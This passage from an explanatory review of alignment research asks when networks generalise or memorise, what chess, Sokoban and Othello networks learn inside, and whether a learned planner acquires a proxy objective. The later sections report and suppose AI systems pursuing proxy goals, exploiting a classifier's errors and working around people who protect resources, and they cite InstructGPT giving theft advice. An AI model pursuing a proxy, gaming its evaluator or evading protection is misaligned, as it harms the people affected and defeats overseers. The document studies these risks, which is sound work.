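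The complexity term stays the same throughout training and favours the general predictor, since a list of urns takes more room than a rule for counting. The loss term grows with $t$ and favours the memorising predictor, which fits the training urns better. Early in training the complexity term is larger and the transformer generalises. Eventually the loss term overtakes it, at the time $t^*$ when $\eta = 0$:

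$$t^* = \left(\frac{\log 2\,\big(C_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\big(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}}\big)}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

As an invented example, suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, the complexity term is 10 and the difference in loss is 0.01. The change then comes after a million steps. Adding urns lengthens the stored list and, as with regression tasks, makes the two predictors more alike. If this doubles the complexity term and halves the difference in loss, the change comes after 16 million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers and found that the time before the change did grow faster than the number of urns. If the difference in loss is small enough, the change won't happen in any realistic amount of training.

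The formula predicted the outputs of trained transformers very well. In linear regression, for example, it explained about 97% of the variation on average. But its three constants must be fitted to each setting, so it can't predict when the change will come in a kind of task that nobody has trained a network on.

Raventós and colleagues reported a diversity threshold above which extra data moved transformers further towards the general solution. In the urn experiments, however, transformers trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. Some of what looks like a fixed threshold may therefore depend on how long researchers trained the models.

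In these experiments, widening the hidden layers, where transformers are thought to store much of what they memorise, made the transformers memorise more. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments on handwritten characters, by contrast, wider networks kept their in-context learning for longer. The results probably differ because Singh's team widened the channel through which all parts of the transformer communicate, which reduced the competition for room in it between memorisation and in-context learning.

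### How much data each solution needs

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate without fitting any constants when each solution should appear. Their model is the urn problem with words in place of balls. Each of $D$ topics is a random set of probabilities over $K$ words. A document is $T$ words drawn from one topic, and the training set contains $N$ documents.

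The specialised solution is to store the topics. Cagnetta and Christensen avoid calling this memorisation, because the network stores the $D$ topics and not the $N$ documents. It has to estimate about $DK$ probabilities from $NT$ words of training text. If there are many more words than probabilities, the best possible learner has an average loss per word that exceeds the loss of the finished specialised solution by about

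$$\frac{DK}{2NT}$$

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 10,000 documents of 100 words each, the training text is a million words long. With 10 topics, the excess is 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the network can learn the topics almost perfectly. With 1,000 topics, the formula gives 0.5 nats, which can't be right, because the difference between knowing a document's topic and treating all words as equally likely is only about 0.42 nats. The formula breaks down because there are now as many probabilities to estimate as words in the training text, which is too short for the network to learn 1,000 topics.

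The general solution is again to count the words so far and add one to each count. Cagnetta and Christensen compare this rule's loss with that of uniform guessing, which treats all words as equally likely. Learning the rule as a table that links every word to every other requires about $K^2$ numbers, which adds about $K^2/(2NT)$ to the loss. The network benefits from the rule only once this added loss is below $G$, the amount by which the fully learned rule improves on uniform guessing. Neither the added loss nor $G$ depends on the number of topics.

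In the example, the cost is 0.5. $G$ is only about 0.02 because a document of 100 words seldom repeats any of the 1,000 possible words. The general rule would need more than a quarter of a million documents, while the specialised solution should appear at around $DK/T$ documents, which is 100 for 10 topics and 10,000 for 1,000 topics. The network would therefore specialise without ever generalising. The general solution can come first only if $D$ is much larger than $K/(2G)$, which here means well over 25,000 topics.

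The order changes with a smaller vocabulary and longer documents. With 32 words, 512 topics and 128 words per document, the general rule becomes worthwhile after fewer than 20 documents and the specialised solution appears at about 128. Cagnetta and Christensen trained a one-layer transformer on such data, and it followed this order. As they enlarged the training set, its loss at first fell equally on training topics and new ones, then fell further on the training topics and rose on the new ones. Transformers trained with other vocabularies and numbers of topics also switched between the two solutions at the predicted points.

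The researchers trained these transformers without a penalty on large weights and chose the best network size for each training set. They conclude that under such conditions, in-context learning must eventually be replaced as the training set grows. Limits on the network's size, its weights or its training could prevent this.

### Too many tasks to store

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied what happens when a network reaches the limit of its capacity. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The best general method is to find earlier occurrences of the current state and see what followed them, while the best memorising method is to recognise the chain and recall its transition probabilities.

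With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformers memorised without ever learning this general method. With more, they learned it first and memorised later. The delay before memorising grew so steeply with the number of chains that a fitted curve reaches infinity at about 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues therefore hypothesise that a transformer of this size would never return to memorising above that number. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the transformers had memorised, gives about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, since the training loss was still falling slowly when the runs ended, and a finite run cannot show whether a transformer would never return to memorising or would do so extremely late.

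The two limits have different causes. At 94 chains, the outcome depends on which method the network learns first, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights could end up with either one. Slowing the learning of the general method roughly doubled the limit. Making memorisation easier, by telling the network which chain it was seeing, raised the limit tenfold.

The upper limit seems to come from capacity. In a simplified network that could only recognise and recall chains, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised chain into predictions lowered the limit by a factor of ten. A larger transformer should therefore be able to return to memorising even when trained on many more than 7,000 chains. This fits the version of Hubinger and colleagues' budget model in which weights can hold only a limited amount of tuned behaviour.

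### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues described networks that changed in the opposite direction. A standard example is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. A network trained on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers soon gets all of its training pairs right and nearly all of the others wrong. After much more training on the same pairs, it begins to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

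Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it as a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network. One memorises the training pairs, and the other computes the sum. The explanation relies on weight decay, the penalty on large weights, which makes the total loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

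where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both circuits can answer every training pair correctly. Once they do, the network can still reduce its loss by giving equally confident answers with smaller weights, so training gradually strengthens whichever circuit is more efficient in this sense.

A memorising circuit needs more weight for every pair it stores, while a circuit that adds needs the same amount however many pairs there are. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising takes one unit of weight per pair and adding takes 2,000 units in total. Memorising then takes less weight for a training set of 1,000 pairs, and adding takes less for 5,000. Generalisation is delayed because the network learns the adding circuit more slowly. If it learned both at the same speed, it would generalise from the start.

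To measure memorising separately from computing the sum, Varma and colleagues forced some networks to memorise by giving them random labels. These networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, but networks that computed the sum did not.

They also predicted that grokking could be reversed. They further trained a network that had learned to add from all the pairs, this time on only a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. Memorising so few pairs was more efficient than adding, even though the subset contained no new or false examples. The critical size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory had predicted. Near that size, the memorising circuit and the general one can also end up with similar strength. In at least 6 of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, the network finished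 with middling accuracy on new pairs.

The main weakness of this account, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that grokking can occur without weight decay. They suspected that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows that grokking can also happen for a simpler reason. In the paper's model, one weak feature of each input determines its label, and hundreds of other features are noise. The network quickly uses chance patterns in the noise to fit most of the training labels. It learns the useful feature slowly because the signal is weak, and it does well on new inputs only after learning that feature.

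Weight decay is unnecessary in this model, and too much of it stops the network from reaching high accuracy. The amount of data matters more. If there are more noise features than training examples, the network can fit every label using noise alone. Training then doesn't push it towards the useful feature, and its accuracy on new inputs stays at chance however long it trains.

Two experiments on modular arithmetic measured the delay before a network generalises. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared 384 training configurations and found that doubling the data made a network generalise about four times sooner, while doubling its width made it only about 1.2 times faster. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports results for 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The delay was inversely proportional to their product, so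 halving either roughly doubled the delay. According to the theory, networks fail to generalise above a critical level of weight decay, and at still higher levels they can't fit the training data.

### Which solution lasts

In 2023, Singh and colleagues described the fading of in-context learning as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. The two are less contradictory than they look, because generalizing to new examples of one task is different from generalizing to new tasks. A network that has grokked addition modulo 113 has replaced stored answers with a rule for that task, so it can add pairs it has never seen but can't add modulo 114. A network that learns in context can handle new tasks, but when this ability fades, knowledge of particular tasks replaces it. In both cases, long training ends with a solution that suits the training tasks.

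The experiments differ in the advantages and disadvantages of storage. In grokking, the stored answers and the rule both fit the training pairs perfectly, so storage brings no lasting advantage in the score, and its disadvantage grows with the number of pairs. In the urn and topic experiments, a network that stores the tasks predicts better than one that works them out each time. Since the number of tasks is fixed, further examples make the stored knowledge more accurate without making it longer.

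| Training data | After moderate training | After very long training |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks, with new examples throughout | Stored tasks | Stored tasks |
| More tasks, but few enough to store | In-context learning | Stored tasks |
| More tasks than the network can store | In-context learning | In-context learning |
| One task, with a small fixed set of examples | Stored answers | Stored answers |
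| One task, with a larger fixed set of examples | Stored answers | A rule for that task |

The table simplifies a good deal. The second row applies only if there is little pressure against large weights and storing the tasks improves the score, which it didn't when the transformer could match identical drawings. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains why weight decay preserved in-context learning in the character experiments, since a circuit that copies labels should need less weight than thousands of stored labels. The last row applies only if the network can learn the rule and any weight decay is not too strong.

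For a finite set of tasks, these results count against the idea that enough training will eventually turn a network into a general learner. The network sees more data for each task as training continues, and if it has room to store every task, a general solution is more likely to be a temporary stage than the end point. A larger network may reach the specialised solution sooner. But the general stage can last a very long time when there are many tasks, so a developer who runs out of money or data may well stop training during it.

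If a program generates a new task for every training sequence, the supply of tasks is effectively endless. The network gets too little data about any one task to make it worth storing, and no task recurs. More training then improves the general solution, but only for the family of tasks the program can generate.

Ordinary text falls between these cases. Some facts and phrases recur many thousands of times and others appear only once, so a language model benefits from storing the common ones and working out the rare ones from context. In the character experiments, moderately unequal frequencies of this kind delayed the decline of in-context learning, but when a few characters dominated the data, in-context learning never appeared. Singh and colleagues thought the variety and unevenness of language might explain why, by 2023, nobody had documented such a decline in a large language model. They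 were more worried about small models that developers train on far more text than usual to make them cheaper to run, and advised testing in-context learning throughout training instead of relying on the loss.

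## What networks trained on a single domain learn inside

In the regression and urn experiments, researchers could write down the likely solutions and compare them with what the network did, but nobody can do that for chess. A network that plays a good move may have looked ahead, or it may have recognised a type of position in which such moves tend to be good. To tell these apart, researchers study the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

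Researchers mostly use two methods to study what these networks learn. The first is a *probe*, a small separate model trained to read something from the network's activations, such as a move the network will make later. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have picked up something else. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a probe for king safety that might really detect the number of pieces on the board. Researchers therefore also use a second method, intervention, in which they change some activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

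### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with hand-coded search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which processes a position once and outputs a move. The network has 109 million weights in 15 layers and, without search, a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

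The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. Black has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The first move looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't seen the third. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's moves separately.)

Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing one square's activations with those from the changed position, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability Leela gives it. In layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the third move would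 land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

One component in a late layer carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Removing the connection between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the component's other 4,095 connections together. Other components each follow the moves of one type of piece. When the researchers stopped these from following a piece's possible moves after the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe could read the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the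 network.

This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but the researchers chose hard puzzles with one clearly best line of play, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. They also didn't test whether Leela compares different lines, which they would call search. Leela did not learn to look ahead from wins and losses alone, because its training also rewarded it for matching the moves that an earlier version had found with hand-coded search.

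Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh (the same player's fourth), although the evidence was weak that far ahead. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela had no clear preference between two lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela favour the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives.

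Leela uses the same component to carry information back from the third, fifth or seventh move when the pattern of squares is similar. But that component matters most when checkmate is near, and a different one is more active otherwise. Cruz could not determine whether Leela plans or has learned a sophisticated form of pattern matching.

### When look-ahead loses

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still output a wrong one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) worked out which move Leela would have made if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The paper repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Look-ahead still seemed to work, and a probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

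The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, but Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to make Leela less responsive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same adjustment raised its success on a general set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, though it also made Leela fail some it had solved before.

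When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move, so the training score did not cause the error. Such positions had probably never come up in Leela's training, and a preference for safety that works in most games overrode the look-ahead. Look-ahead is therefore one influence among several in Leela, whereas arguments about inner misalignment often assume that a learned optimiser, if there is one, controls what the network does.

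In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down a newer Leela network into many small features, each responding to something specific, such as an enemy knight. For each position, they identified the 100 features that most affected each of the network's two top-ranked moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network rated one move much higher than the other. This looks more like many specialised parts working in parallel than one procedure that evaluates each move in turn, although moves involving different pieces would use some different features anyway.

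The position that Lin and colleagues examined most closely let White checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 29%. Switching off the network's detection of one of White's pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, raised the probability to 91%. A program that searched even one move ahead would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn. A network can therefore play very well and still have gaps that systematic search would not have, though one case can't show how common they are.

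### Chess with different rules

These studies did not test whether Leela's look-ahead would work in another game, but other researchers have tried similar transformers on variants of chess. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, which makes memorised openings useless. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a chess network with 9 million weights was rated 2054 in ordinary fast games but only 1539 in Chess960.

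In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights on over 500 million ordinary chess positions, each labelled with the move preferred by the search-based engine Stockfish. They also tested it on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no other pieces. White has no king to checkmate, so Black has to capture everything instead. The network played on Lichess and in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish or, for Horde, a related engine.

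| Game | Legal moves | Lichess rating | Place in tournament of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.9% | 1550 | 3rd |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 1571 | 5th |
| Horde | 96.0% | 1178 | 6th |

The network's knowledge of how the pieces move carried over even to very strange boards, but its strategy carried over much less well. Its Lichess rating in Chess960 held up, perhaps because human opponents also can't use the openings they have memorised. But against Stockfish, which searches the same way from any starting position, the network did clearly worse in Chess960 than in ordinary chess.

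Horde is a harsh test of whether a planner can pursue a different goal. The network's only input is the position, so it can't be told that Black now wins by capturing pawns. The network's failure shows that the whole system falls short of general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, which takes the goal as an input, but it doesn't rule out that the internal machinery could serve another goal.

### Plans in Sokoban

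Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers at several institutions have studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search and no examples of search to imitate. Its network runs the same three layers three times before each move, reusing its weights in a way that an ordinary transformer can't in a single pass.

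The agent behaves as though it plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that letting their version compute for six extra steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. It had also learned to gain extra time to compute by walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo. A probe could predict with over 90% accuracy where it would push the boxes up to 50 steps later.

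In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such plans control the agent. For each square, one probe read the direction from which the agent would next enter, and another read the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The researchers could then draw the plan for a whole level as arrows. Over successive steps of computation, the arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. If a route turned out to be blocked, the agent often replaced it with a longer one.

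The researchers then rewrote the plans. A probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "left" or "never". To insert an answer into the plan at a particular square, they added these weights to the square's activations $g$:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then used this method to mark the short route as "never" and direct the agent's plan along the long one. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when they used random probe weights of similar size. A similar change made it push a box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% with random weights. During the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage that probes could first read its plans.

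Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a network that doesn't repeat its layers and from an agent trained on a simplified Pac-Man. The Pac-Man result shows that the same kind of network can learn to plan in a different game when trained on it, but not that a planner learned in one game works in another. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

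### A planner made of Sokoban moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and traced part of the planning algorithm in the weights. Some of the network's activations form maps of the level, with one number for each square. A high number on one of the "right" maps means that a box on that square will go right. Small groups of weights, applied in the same way at every square, extend these paths. One group copies a high number one square to the right, because that is where a push would take the box. Another extends them backwards from the target.

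Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two good paths leave the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active. Erasing the network's memory of the 59 maps that hold paths reduced its success rate by 57.6%, while erasing 37 other maps reduced it by 10.5%.

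This planner is more general than the agent around it. The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths tended to fade before they were complete. When the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times stronger, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. But the weights encode Sokoban's rules, so they would draw the wrong paths in a version of the game where boxes slid until they hit something. The planner can plan toward a target anywhere on the board, but nobody has shown that it could handle a different kind of goal, such as arranging the boxes in a line.

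Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimiser and say that it settles the question of whether learned optimisers that act in an environment exist. They base this on its planning and the strength of its paths, which acts much like an estimate of value. This estimate differs slightly from the base objective. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step in training, but the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length. The agent usually prefers short routes because a short path grows to its full length first. The researchers used the difference between the estimate and the objective to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

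Whether this agent counts as a learned optimiser depends on how strictly we interpret Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the system represent its objective internally. Part of the agent's preference lies in how fast paths grow and isn't stored as a number. If the agent does count, it shows that a learned optimiser can arise in a network of about 1.3 million weights and be harmless, because this one plans only how to move boxes in a warehouse.

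### Rules of thumb in Othello and arithmetic

In other networks, researchers looked for an algorithm and found a large collection of rules. Othello is a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs by trapping them at both ends. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board. It still learned to track the discs, and changing its internal record of the board changed its predictions. Many people took this as evidence that it had learned how the game works.

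*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, examined how the network updates its record of the board. The network appears to use many separate rules, each covering a few squares. For example, one rule might mark a particular disc as having changed colour when someone has just played on a certain square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. A person would use one rule for captures everywhere on the board. The network's rules give the right answer nearly as often, but it would have to learn new ones for a larger board.

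A network trained only on modular addition can learn a general algorithm that places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), cited by Sandmann and colleagues, found that language models instead do arithmetic through many rules of thumb. For instance, one neuron might respond when the answer falls within a certain range, and the combined effect of many neurons singles out the answer. The language models had much broader training but learned a less general way to add, so broad training doesn't guarantee a general algorithm for every task it covers. Arithmetic is a tiny part of what a language model has to predict, and most sums in ordinary text are short, so there may be little pressure to replace rules that already work.

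### What has to vary

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed a reason for such differences. The researchers looked inside an agent that had learned CoinRun, the platform game in which Ruthenis saw evidence of narrow learning. A character runs to the right, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and finishes by touching a coin at the far end. (Agents trained this way later ran past the coin when researchers moved it.)

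The objects that the agent clearly detected were ones whose arrangement varied from level to level. Hilton and colleagues suggested that clear features at a given level of abstraction appear only if the training data are diverse at that level. In support of this *diversity hypothesis*, they found that agents trained on more levels had more interpretable features and did better on new levels.

A feature that people can interpret isn't necessarily general, and the two could increase together for some other reason. Still, the hypothesis fits the other games. The Sokoban agent trained on 900,000 levels with different layouts but the same rules, and its planner handles new layouts but has the rules built into its weights. Chess networks train on a huge variety of positions, but the moves each piece can make and the goal of checkmate stay the same. Chess and Sokoban may have been hard enough for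 training to favor planning, but that difficulty didn't train either network to treat the rules as something that could change.

### Orbits without gravity

Physics offers a clear contrast between a rule that fits one task and a law that covers many. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

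$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be next year. Newton's law also covers falling apples and the tides.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits and tested which kind of knowledge it had learned. They gave the trained model a small amount of data from a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and looked at how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the remaining forces correctly.

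The model predicted orbits very accurately but was poor at predicting forces. A program that searched for the formula best matching the model's predictions produced a nonsensical law of gravity. The model was trained heavily, on up to 20 billion tokens (the small units of data that a transformer reads), so a shortage of the same kind of data is unlikely to explain the failure.

The training task may explain the result better. A model can continue an orbit if it knows the ellipse, so it could earn an excellent score without representing any force. This fits Nayebi's conclusion that training selects only for distinctions that affect the score. The model might still contain some information about forces that the extra training failed to bring out. However, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also reports that models that scored higher on this kind of test did better when adapted to other tasks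 that depend on the same laws, so the test does measure something useful.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examined why the forces had not emerged and found that small changes to the training could produce them. The transformer learned to fit ellipses once it predicted positions as continuous numbers and was trained with noise added to its inputs. When it was then limited to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to a long stretch of the orbit and learned to represent the force instead, which billions of extra training tokens had not achieved. The same architecture can therefore arrive at Kepler's solution or Newton's, depending on which is easier under the training conditions.

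### Recognising search

The game-playing networks show that training on one domain can produce planning, even without built-in search or examples of search to copy. The planning found so far is fitted to its domain. It works in new mazes of boxes or new chess positions, but no study has shown it working under different rules or towards a different kind of goal. Leela also uses rules of thumb that can override its planning, and the Othello and orbit models show that a network can predict very well with less general methods.

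We can't conclude that general search is absent from all these networks, because researchers don't agree on what it would look like. They usually look for signs that a network lists possible solutions and rates them. *Searching for Search* points out that people often search in other ways. A chess player may first look for threats, since any good plan must deal with them, and only later consider complete lines of play. A network that searched through threats might never represent the candidate moves that a probe was trained to find.

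A network may also store its candidates in a compressed form that looks like noise, so a failed probe shows only that the information isn't there in the form the researchers expected. *Searching for Search* suggests looking instead for a part of the network that specifies the goal and a separate part that can work towards whatever goal it receives. If replacing the goal changed the plan, that would be better evidence of general search than any number of correct moves. The Sokoban interventions came close to this, but they changed the route rather than the kind of goal.

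Research on the Sokoban agent shows that a negative result can be weak evidence. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no signs that the agent rated competing plans, and no link between how much extra time helped it on a level and how much work a standard search program needed to solve that level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search by generating several plans and choosing the best. A year later, a team that included several of the same researchers examined the same network's weights and found competing paths that grew side by side and suppressed each other until the stronger one won.

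## Whether a general learner acquires a proxy objective

The Sokoban agent's planner ranks routes by a quantity that differs slightly from its training reward, which matters little in a warehouse game. A far more general planner might acquire a criterion that differs from the base objective in more important ways. The argument for expecting this has five steps:

1. A general planner needs a criterion for choosing between plans.
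2. Training tests that criterion only through the planner's behaviour in training situations.
3. Several criteria produce equally good behaviour in those situations.
4. Training may settle on a proxy because it is simpler than the base objective or easier to learn first.
5. In new situations, the planner competently pursues the proxy.

### Whether a general learner needs a goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) defines planning towards an internal goal by three conditions. A network must represent outcomes its behaviour could influence, predict which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently use these predictions to choose plans that lead to a favoured kind of outcome. A general planner meets the third condition almost by definition.

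A network that only learns in context, like the transformers that learned regression, may meet none of them. Such a learner can still behave as if it had the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of the letters in an expression such as "j + o − 6" and then evaluates it. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it asked pointless questions such as "What's 6?"

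Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's misgeneralised goal as asking at least one question before answering. The ambiguity came from the prompt, so a model can pick up a proxy at run time without any change to its weights. But a model that only predicted how such dialogues continue would produce the same questions, so the experiment doesn't show that Gopher had a goal about the world.

Shah and colleagues also tested an agent trained with reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. During training it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the order after the partner left. When the researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

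The sphere agent received its past reward as an input, so it could have noticed the penalties and started to explore. The bandit networks learned to use the same kind of input because they couldn't play well without it. But the sphere agent's partners were always right during training, so trusting them over the reward never led to a penalty. Learning at run time therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will pursue the reward, even if the reward is one of its inputs.

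### Why training might favour a proxy

An agent can fail to learn the base objective even when its environment contains enough information to identify it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn it on. If the base objective is to turn on the lamp, the delay before the reward shows that the reward is for the lamp, not the button press. But an agent that tries to press the button as often as possible behaves exactly like one that tries to get as much lamplight as possible. Training scores only behaviour, so both agents get the same score and training can't favour either on that basis.

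Other pressures could then decide between the two objectives. One is that pursuing a proxy takes less computation at run time. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces their chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing it without this reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues expect this advantage to grow in complex environments, where there is more to work out. Tight limits on computing time would increase it further. Such limits also make learned optimisers less likely to appear, but those that do appear could be misaligned more often.

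A proxy may also have a shorter description than the base objective, since any base objective has many proxies and some are probably simpler. Training may also produce a proxy before it produces the base objective. For example, if the base objective is to please a house's owner, a robot that pursues it has to predict how its actions affect the dirt and how the dirt affects the owner. A robot that aims for clean floors needs only the first prediction. Gradient descent works in small steps, so it may first find the objective that requires fewer predictions. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect learned optimisers to become good at pursuing proxies before they become aligned, if they ever do.

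Simplicity can also favour the intended objective. Ngo and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English and found that it also followed them in French. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", and here the simpler goal was better. But "follow instructions" is also simpler than "follow harmless instructions", and the same model gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues consider this only a possible case of goal misgeneralisation, because OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured such advice.

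### Four kinds of failure and success

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that tries to collect as much dust as possible. In training, cleaning the floor is the easiest way to do this. The table compares this robot with three others that would also do well in the home where they were trained.

| Algorithm | What it was fitted to | In a new home |
|---|---|---|
| General planner | Clean floors (intended) | Finds the dirt and removes it |
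| General planner | Dust in the bag (proxy) | Cleans the floor, or vacuums the soil out of a potted plant if that is easier |
| Fixed route | Clean floors (intended) | Bumps into furniture and misses most of the dirt |
| Fixed rule | Small objects on the floor (proxy) | Picks up crumbs and earrings |

The last two robots have no objective in the strict sense. Their routes and rules only happened to serve one in the first home. A stored route usually just fails in a new place because it can't adapt, so after one wrong turn the rest of its moves are wrong too.

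Langosco and colleagues tested whether their formal definition could detect this difference in a small gridworld. One policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Their method gave it a 7% probability of being goal-directed. Another policy reliably went to where the goal had been in training, and the method gave it a probability of 99.99%.

A planner with a proxy objective can perform worse as its abilities improve. Ngo and colleagues describe a planner with one part that predicts the results of its actions and another that rates those results. If the ratings are systematically wrong, better predictions help the planner reach the wrong outcomes. Better predictions would help the dust-collecting robot find the potted plant, but they wouldn't help a robot that follows a fixed route.

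A task-specific solution can still do harm where simple actions have large effects. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As it learned to chop, the agent cut down every tree in most of its environments, and it took a long time to learn to leave some standing. It still drove the trees to extinction when the game was changed so that they couldn't grow back once all were gone. This takes no planning, but a capable planner could also look for ways around someone trying to protect the trees, which a simple chopping rule can't do.

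The fifth step of the argument also assumes that a planner with a wrong criterion will pursue it coherently. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute this with the example of a system that plans operations for a hospital. A language model proposes many plans, and the system picks the one that a trained classifier rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the features the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans wouldn't give such a plan an extreme score.

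The example shows that combining strong search with a simple internal score does not necessarily produce a dangerous agent. The result is still bad for the patients, but it looks more like a malfunction than competent pursuit of a proxy. It also depends on using a crude classifier. A planner that rated plans by accurate predictions of their effects on the world would have fewer errors of this kind to exploit.

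### Early experiments with agents

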